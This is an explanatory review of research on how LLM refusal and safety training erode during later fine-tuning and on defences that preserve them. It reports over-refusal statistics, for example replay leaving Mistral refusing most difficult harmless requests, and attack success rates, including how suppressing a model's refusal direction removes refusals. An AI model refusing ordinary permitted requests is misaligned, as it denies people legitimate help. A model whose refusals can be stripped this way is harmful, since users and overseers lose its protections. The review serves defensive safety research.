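In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how model size affects the loss of safety during fine-tuning while studying a way to repair that loss. They used LoRA to fine-tune chat models separately on reasoning, medical conversations, code and tool use, with three runs per task. An automatic classifier then judged the models' answers to harmful requests.

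Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the smaller ones lost more safety, but between Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion, the larger one lost more. Larger models generally gained more on the new tasks, so the comparison did not hold the amount of learning constant. Farn and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine how much safety a model loses.

Thede and colleagues covered a much wider range in *CapTrack*, from 4 to 80 billion parameters, and found no clear effect of size on how much refusal of unsafe requests decreased. Size mattered for some other behaviours. For example, smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly. The 80-billion-parameter model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its parameter count isn't directly comparable with the others.

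Ji and colleagues found that their larger models lost safety faster at first, and they found the same tendency to revert in a model with 72 billion parameters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the pattern as a faster initial decline followed by a slower one. Large models could therefore look more fragile in a short test than in a long one.

Studies of forgetting in general also disagree about the effect of model size. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that forgetting became more severe as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. It suggests that larger models start with higher scores and so have more to lose. For example, if a large model falls from 65% to 45% on four-option questions and a small one falls from 35% to 30%, the large model loses four times as many points, but both lose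 half of their margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found the opposite in models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text and measured how much its loss on the original pre-training data rose. The increase followed

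ΔL = A·D^β/((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of new text, p is the share of pre-training data replayed during fine-tuning, and the other letters are fitted constants. For scientific papers, α was 0.74, so doubling the size of the model reduced the first term to 60% of its previous value. Across all 12 kinds of text, it fell to between 57% and 80%.

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models must divide their capacity between old and new data, while large ones can fit both. But their replay results point to overwriting instead. For scientific papers, where B = 544, replaying 1% of pre-training data reduced forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger, and it barely changed performance on the new text. If the models had lacked capacity, protecting the old knowledge should have made the new text harder to learn.

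The fine-tuning learning rate also differed between sizes. It was set to a thirtieth of each model's peak pre-training rate, so it was more than three times higher for the three smallest models than for the two largest. These higher rates could account for some of the extra forgetting in small models.

| Study | Parameters | Old behaviour | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farn and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 1.5 to 7 billion | Safe answers | Smaller models lost more |
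| Farn and colleagues, Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 billion | Safe answers | The larger model lost more |
| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion | Refusal of unsafe requests | No clear trend |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Safe answers, before training on unsafe ones | Larger models lost more at first |
| *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* | 1 to 7 billion | General knowledge and reasoning | Larger models lost more |
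| Bethune and colleagues | 0.04 to 1.27 billion | Prediction of pre-training text | Smaller models lost more |

### Why the length of pre-training matters

Two models of the same size can respond differently to fine-tuning if one of them trained for longer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training. The base model kept improving with more pre-training data, but after tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion.

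The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. To find the cause, they pre-trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models with longer pre-training. When this growing sensitivity outweighs the benefit of further pre-training, the fine-tuned model gets worse.

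A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no sign of overtraining. Larger models may resist it, or this one may not have trained for long enough relative to its size. The smaller model began to degrade at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger one was trained on only about 430. If the onset depends on this ratio, the larger model would begin to degrade at around 17.5 trillion tokens.

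Results on quantization also suggest that the ratio of training data to model size matters. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), at every model size tested, rounding the weights after training did more damage to models trained on more data. For the same amount of data, the damage was smaller in larger models. The paper's intuitive explanation is that more training packs more information into the weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it.

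### Full capacity or sharper curvature

That explanation sounds like a shortage of capacity, but sensitivity can grow even in a network with room for everything it needs to learn. The overtraining study by Springer and colleagues shows this with a linear network that multiplies two d × d weight matrices. The network can represent its task exactly, and it learns the task's features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. It also creates a new way for noise to do damage, which adds 2dγ²σ if the noise in each weight has variance γ². The loss under noise therefore changes by about

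(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.9, but learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. So weak features learned late in training can make the network worse under noise, even though they improve it when the weights are undisturbed.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, directly test the capacity explanation, which holds that a model that fits its pre-training data better must forget more of that data to fit new data. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), seemed to support this explanation, since the loss on the new data largely predicted forgetting, however many parameters the researchers tuned. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates. When copies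 of the same model reached the same training loss, those trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more, so capacity could not be the whole explanation.

They attribute overtraining mainly to developers lowering the learning rate late in pre-training. Consider a single weight x with loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step takes x further from the minimum, so training cannot settle there. Lowering η from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit on λ from 200 to 2,000 and lets the model settle in much sharper minima.

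Some developers keep the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lower it only at the end, which helps separate the two explanations. If the model were gradually filling up, its sensitivity should rise throughout. Rofin and colleagues examined two models trained this way. In both, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate is also unlikely to be the only cause, because the small models in the overtraining study became more sensitive with more data even though all of them ended at a learning rate of zero.

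A stronger test changes the sharpness of a model without changing its size. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights θ whose loss L stays low even after the worst small disturbance ε:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Models with 60 million parameters were trained on 192 billion tokens, with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), then fine-tuned on code. When both models had reached the same loss on the code, the pre-training loss had risen by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM models also forgot less than ordinary models that had started with the same pre-training loss. This second comparison is needed because a model that learned less in pre-training might have less to forget.

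SAM also helped at a larger scale, when Watts and colleagues applied it to the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. The resulting model lost 31% less on general tests after maths training and 40% less after 4-bit quantization, although forgetting did not improve after training on music data. These experiments are the best evidence that curvature can cause forgetting when capacity stays the same. Packing more information into the weights may still be one cause of sharpness, but training can evidently avoid much of it.

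These overtraining and sharpness experiments all measured capabilities from pre-training. Models learn to refuse later, so the loss on refusal could have a different curvature from the pre-training loss. Researchers would need to repeat the SAM comparison with safety-trained models to find out whether flatter pre-training also protects refusal.

### What comparisons of released models can establish

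Released models of different sizes often also differ in training length and safety data. If a developer trains a whole family on 15 trillion tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters is trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter, while one with 7 billion is trained on about 2,100. The smaller model might lose more of its safety training because it is overtrained. This could explain a pattern like the one in the Qwen family, though the Gemma result would need another explanation.

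Changing the safety training can have a large effect even when model size stays fixed. When Guo and colleagues trained their Llama model on 10,000 safety examples, harmless fine-tuning raised its attack success rate (ASR) from zero to 59.6%. With 256 safety examples, the same fine-tuning raised it to 85.7%. A 26-point difference between two released models of different sizes could therefore come entirely from their safety training.

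The mixed results show that larger models do not always keep their safety training better. They also suggest that scarce capacity is not the main cause of safety loss in models with billions of parameters, since safety retention would then improve fairly steadily with size. Size may still have an effect, which differences in training length or safety data could be hiding. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train small and large models for both short and long periods, give them all the same safety data, and compare them after they had learned the new task equally well.

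## Ways to protect safety behaviours during later training

To protect safety behaviours, developers can change the original safety training so that later training is less likely to undo it. During later training, they can repeat safety examples, keep the model's outputs close to the original ones, or restrict how its weights and activations change. Afterwards, they can merge the new model with an older one. A fair test of these methods measures over-refusal as well as the attack success rate (ASR).

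### Replay and distillation

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado separated the effect of repeating safety examples from the effect of keeping the model's outputs from changing. They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: Python code, summaries of German news, and science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task, tried all six task orders, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

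Without protection, both models became less safe in every order. Llama's average ASR rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and Mistral's rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. The order mattered a lot. Llama's ASR rose to only 10.4% when science questions came first, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of the two orders that put them last.

The unprotected models also refused fewer harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, Llama refused 72.4% before fine-tuning and 12.3% after. The training had weakened refusal in general, including unnecessary refusals.

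For the protected runs, the researchers mixed the same 500 safety examples into the data for each task. These were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss was

L = L_task + β·L_replay + α·L_distill.

L_replay is the ordinary supervised loss on the written answers to the safety examples. L_distill is the average squared difference between the model's raw scores for each possible next token and the original model's scores. The researchers switched each term on or off by setting α and β to 0 or 1.

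To see how the terms differ, suppose the answer to a harmful request begins with "Sorry", and the original model scores "Sorry" at 8 and "Sure" at 3. If fine-tuning moves the scores to 6 and 5, both terms push them apart again. Distillation stops when they are back at 8 and 3, and would move them closer together if they reached 10 and 1. The replay loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so replay can make a model more inclined to refuse than it was originally.

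The results follow this pattern. The table gives averages over three of the six orders because the researchers tested each term alone only in those three. XSTest is an easier set of harmless requests.

| Model | Training | ASR | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None added | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral | Unprotected | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
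| Mistral | Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral | Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama | None added | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama | Unprotected | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama | Replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama | Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama | Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Mistral had originally complied with half of the harmful requests, so replay amounted to new and much stricter safety training. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, which was good for Llama's ASR but preserved most of Mistral's harmful compliance and nearly all of Llama's over-refusal.

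The mix of safety examples also affects refusals and ASR. In two of the orders, the researchers trained Mistral with both terms and equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Compared with the original mix, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while ASR rose by about 6 points and 1 point, respectively.

Protection did not noticeably reduce performance on the new tasks in any run. Mistral's average score on code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 out of 100 with or without it. A developer who checked only the task scores and the ASR would have chosen replay and missed that Mistral now refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests.

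### Choosing the safety examples

Safety examples are expensive to write and check, so it helps to know which ones work best. Pham and colleagues found in their replay experiment that a few hundred random examples greatly reduce harm, and they also tested ways of selecting examples. They sorted the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, then added 50 of each kind to the training data. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

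Their behaviour-aware sampling therefore picks only such refusals and spreads them evenly across categories of harm. The next table shows a Llama 2 model's ASR on requests designed to get past refusal, after training on 20,000 general instructions plus the safety examples. Without safety examples, the ASR was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random examples | Selected refusals |
|---|---|---|
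| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing which safety examples to include helped most at around 100 to 150 examples and hardly mattered by 500. Because too many safety examples cause over-refusal, a developer may prefer a small, well-chosen set even when more are available.

The same examples worked better in a model that already had safety training. With 100 random examples, the base version of Llama 3 scored 1.80 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, while the chat version scored 0.83. The chat model had evidently kept something useful from its earlier training, though this could include a better understanding of instructions as well as safety.

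### Restricting updates and merging models

Developers can also use stored safety examples to correct each update without training on their answers directly. A method called averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) computes one gradient for the new task and another for the safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

g′ = g_task − (g_task·g_safe/‖g_safe‖²) g_safe.

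In the earlier example of gradient conflict, the gradients were (2, 1) for maths and (−1, 1) for refusal. Their dot product is −1 and ‖g_safe‖² is 2, so the corrected gradient is (1.5, 1.5). To a first approximation, with a learning rate of 0.1, the maths loss falls by 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the refusal loss stays the same instead of rising by 0.1.

Merging happens after training. MagMax, one merging method, compares how far each weight had moved from its base value after safety training and after training on the new task. It keeps the larger change, regardless of direction, multiplies it by a chosen constant and adds the result to the base value. For example, if safety training raised a weight by 0.03 and maths training then brought it back to 0.01 above its base value, MagMax would restore the 0.03 increase, before scaling. If maths training had instead moved the weight to 0.05 below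 its base value, MagMax would keep that change and lose the one from safety training.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six methods from research on catastrophic forgetting. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then used LoRA to fine-tune it on school maths, the sentiment of film reviews or Python code. Besides A-GEM and MagMax, they tested:

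- **Distillation** on stored safety examples, which they call dark experience replay.
- **Refresh learning**, which replays safety examples but briefly "unlearns" before each update to avoid memorising them.
- **Learning without forgetting**, which holds the model's last hidden states near their old values on the new task's data, so it needs no safety examples.
- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)**, which penalises changes to important weights.

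The methods that store safety examples used 250 of them for maths and sentiment and 500 for code.

| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: accuracy | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: ASR | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Distillation | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
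| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The three methods that used stored safety examples kept ASR below 2% on every task. EWC, which protects individual weights, left the model unsafe after training on maths and more than halved its score on code, so it was less effective here and reduced task performance more. Merging also did worse than the methods that used stored examples.

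Any loss of task performance from the better methods is hard to measure precisely. Distillation lowered maths accuracy by 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 test questions, which could easily be chance. But all six methods lowered maths accuracy, so there may be a small real loss. A-GEM caused no measured drop in sentiment performance or in the main code score.

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in runs where 10% of the new data was harmful. After maths training on this mix, the model refused 1.3% of harmless requests without protection, 14.4% with distillation and 3.0% with learning without forgetting. At this harmful share, learning without forgetting seems the best compromise because it also kept ASR at 2.7%, but its ASR rose to 55.6% when the share was 20%, compared with 3.5% for distillation.

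Distillation looks much more effective here than in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, where it left Mistral's ASR at 46.7%. This is probably because Alssum and colleagues distilled from a model they had just trained on thousands of refusals, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado distilled from the released Mistral model, which was already unsafe.

### Protecting refusal inside the network

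*RefusalGuard* describes a method that protects the activations behind refusal. It first finds a few directions in each chosen layer that control refusal in the original chat model. It then freezes all the original weights and learns small edits to the activations. If an edit changes a layer's activations by δ, and P keeps only the part of δ that lies along the refusal directions, the training loss is

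L = L_task + λ · average of ‖Pδ‖².

For example, if refusal depends only on the first of two activations, an edit of (3, 2) adds 9λ to the loss for that input, while (0, 2) adds nothing. The penalty uses only data from the new task, but it can protect refusal even if that data contains no harmful requests, because each edit can move activations only along a few learned directions.

After ordinary LoRA training on maths, medical questions or general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 33% to 40% on three sets of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, the ASR was 3.5% to 5.5%, and accuracy on the new tasks was about 2 points lower. For Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on maths was 3.7 points lower. In a further test on the Llama model, the same kind of edits without the penalty gave an ASR of 41%. A moderate penalty reduced the ASR to 12% and lowered the task score by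 about 1 point, while a strong penalty reduced the ASR to 7% and lowered the task score by about 3 points.

The accuracy figures may be unreliable, because the exact-match scores on maths are higher than the accuracy scores, even though exact match is meant to be stricter. The study also didn't measure over-refusal.

A model can keep its refusal direction and still be unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared each model's refusal direction before and after training. In Mistral, distillation left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976, but the attack success rate was 46.7%. Replay and unprotected training changed the direction much more, to similarities of 0.718 and 0.737, yet replay produced the safest model and unprotected training the least safe.

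After replay, refusal may even come to depend on a different direction or layer. Suppressing the refusal direction removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama model, but suppressing the new model's own refusal direction after replay removed only 6%. The RefusalGuard results are consistent with this because those models were fairly safe to begin with, and preserving a model's original activations tends to preserve its original behaviour, safe or not.

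Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested SafeLoRA, which corrects the weights after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, it finds the main directions of the difference between the chat model and its base version. If the fine-tuning update points too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects the update onto them. The default setting lowered Llama's ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised Mistral's slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. A stricter setting lowered Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4% in the one order tested. The weak default result makes sense if, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, the main differences between chat and base models are not specific to safety.

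Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7% under SafeLoRA, which the researchers consider a drawback. However, the original model had refused 72.4%, so the projection may simply have restored some of the original behaviour, both good and bad.

SaLoRA, a related method, freezes a separate safety module during fine-tuning, but experiments with frozen weights by Wei and colleagues suggest that freezing alone may give little protection.

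### Defences that make the loss worse

Some defences assume that the new data contain harmful examples and can backfire when the data are harmless. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, tested several of them on harmless medical and financial data. The original model had an attack success rate of 4.5%.

| Defence | ASR after medical training | ASR after financial training |
|---|---|---|
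| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| Safety-anchored fine-tuning | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during training in the direction that most increases the training loss, so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances. When the training data include no harmful examples, the paper argues, disturbances in this direction push the representations towards harmful behaviour. SAP uses a detector trained on harmful examples to guide its disturbances. Harmless data never trigger the detector, so the disturbances become arbitrary. That would explain why SAP made the model less safe after medical training but slightly safer after financial training.

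The damage from Vaccine in the medical case is too large to dismiss. The differences for the other established defences are much smaller, and some could be due to chance.

Safety-anchored fine-tuning finds the small disturbance that moves the model's outputs furthest from those of a frozen copy of the original, then trains the model to resist it. It also penalises changes in the layers that drift most. On code, the resulting model solved 78% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning, so in this test better safety did not reduce the new skill.

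### Making the first safety training harder to undo

All of these methods work only if whoever does the later training uses them, and a company that downloads a released model may not. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the original reinforcement learning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward. The new method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), considers how low the average could fall if later training shifted the model's answer probabilities by a limited amount. The worst such shift favours bad answers, multiplying the probability of an answer with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(−r/λ). Working this out leads to a new quantity to maximise,

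J = −λ log(average of e^(−r/λ)).

A smaller λ makes J penalise low rewards more heavily. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.9, while another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9, so ordinary training treats them as equal. With λ = 0.2, J is 0.9 for the consistent model and about 0.45 for the other. FRPO therefore favours safety that doesn't depend on luck to avoid a few very bad answers.

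The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, using either FRPO or the ordinary method. Both methods reached similar safety at first. After later training on Alpaca or school maths, the FRPO models stayed safer, and the advantage was larger for Mistral. Models trained with either method learned the new task about equally well. Mistral scored 56.2% on maths after FRPO and 55.5% after the ordinary method.

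Sabbaghi and colleagues found that FRPO also helped a model keep its maths ability during later training. They trained one version of a Qwen model on harder maths with the ordinary method and another with FRPO. Both scored 73.0%. After fine-tuning on code, the ordinary model's maths score fell to 42.3%, compared with 64.5% for the FRPO model with the best setting of λ. Their coding scores were almost identical, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

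FRPO needs no extra computation, but only the developer who does the original reinforcement learning can apply it. It also assumes that later training changes the model's outputs by a limited amount. Most of the 48 fine-tuning runs tested, which used different data, learning rates and methods, stayed within the assumed range, and larger changes generally ruined the model's helpfulness anyway. Sharpness-aware minimization during the safety training also helped, though less than FRPO. Replaying a small number of safety requests during the later training protected FRPO models further.

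Developers could start even earlier by adding safety material during pre-training, as Sam and colleagues did. But using their most successful schedule on an existing model would require repeating most of its pre-training.

### What successful protection shows about capacity

If one set of weights preserves the original safety and performs fully on the new tasks, the model had room for both. Llama came close to this with distillation. Its ASR and over-refusal barely changed, and it learned the new tasks about as well as the unprotected model. The fine-tuning also changed only the attention weights. The rise in ASR to 38.3% without protection therefore can't have come from a lack of room for refusal alongside these three tasks. However, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test a wide range of other abilities, and protecting refusal might have shifted some of the damage to them.

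A failed defence is much weaker evidence of a capacity shortage. EWC left Llama 2 unsafe after maths training, but distillation and A-GEM kept the same model safe with little or no loss of performance. EWC evidently failed because of how it restricted the update.

Over-refusal in the Mistral results seems to come mainly from the training data, since changing the mix of safety examples reduced it in a model of the same size. The attack success rate (ASR) also rose, though, so it would be worth adding harmless examples without removing any harmful ones. Over-refusal could still be a subtler sign of crowding if a model lacks the capacity to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

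Larger models may still be easier to protect. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters the same kind of safety training, then fine-tuned them on maths. When fine-tuning changed the models' outputs by similar amounts, the larger models tended to keep more of their safety. The similar safety training makes this a better comparison than most, but larger models may have learned more from it. If capacity were the reason, smaller models should have to give up more performance on the new task to stay equally safe. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same replay examples and measuring ASR, over-refusal and task accuracy together.
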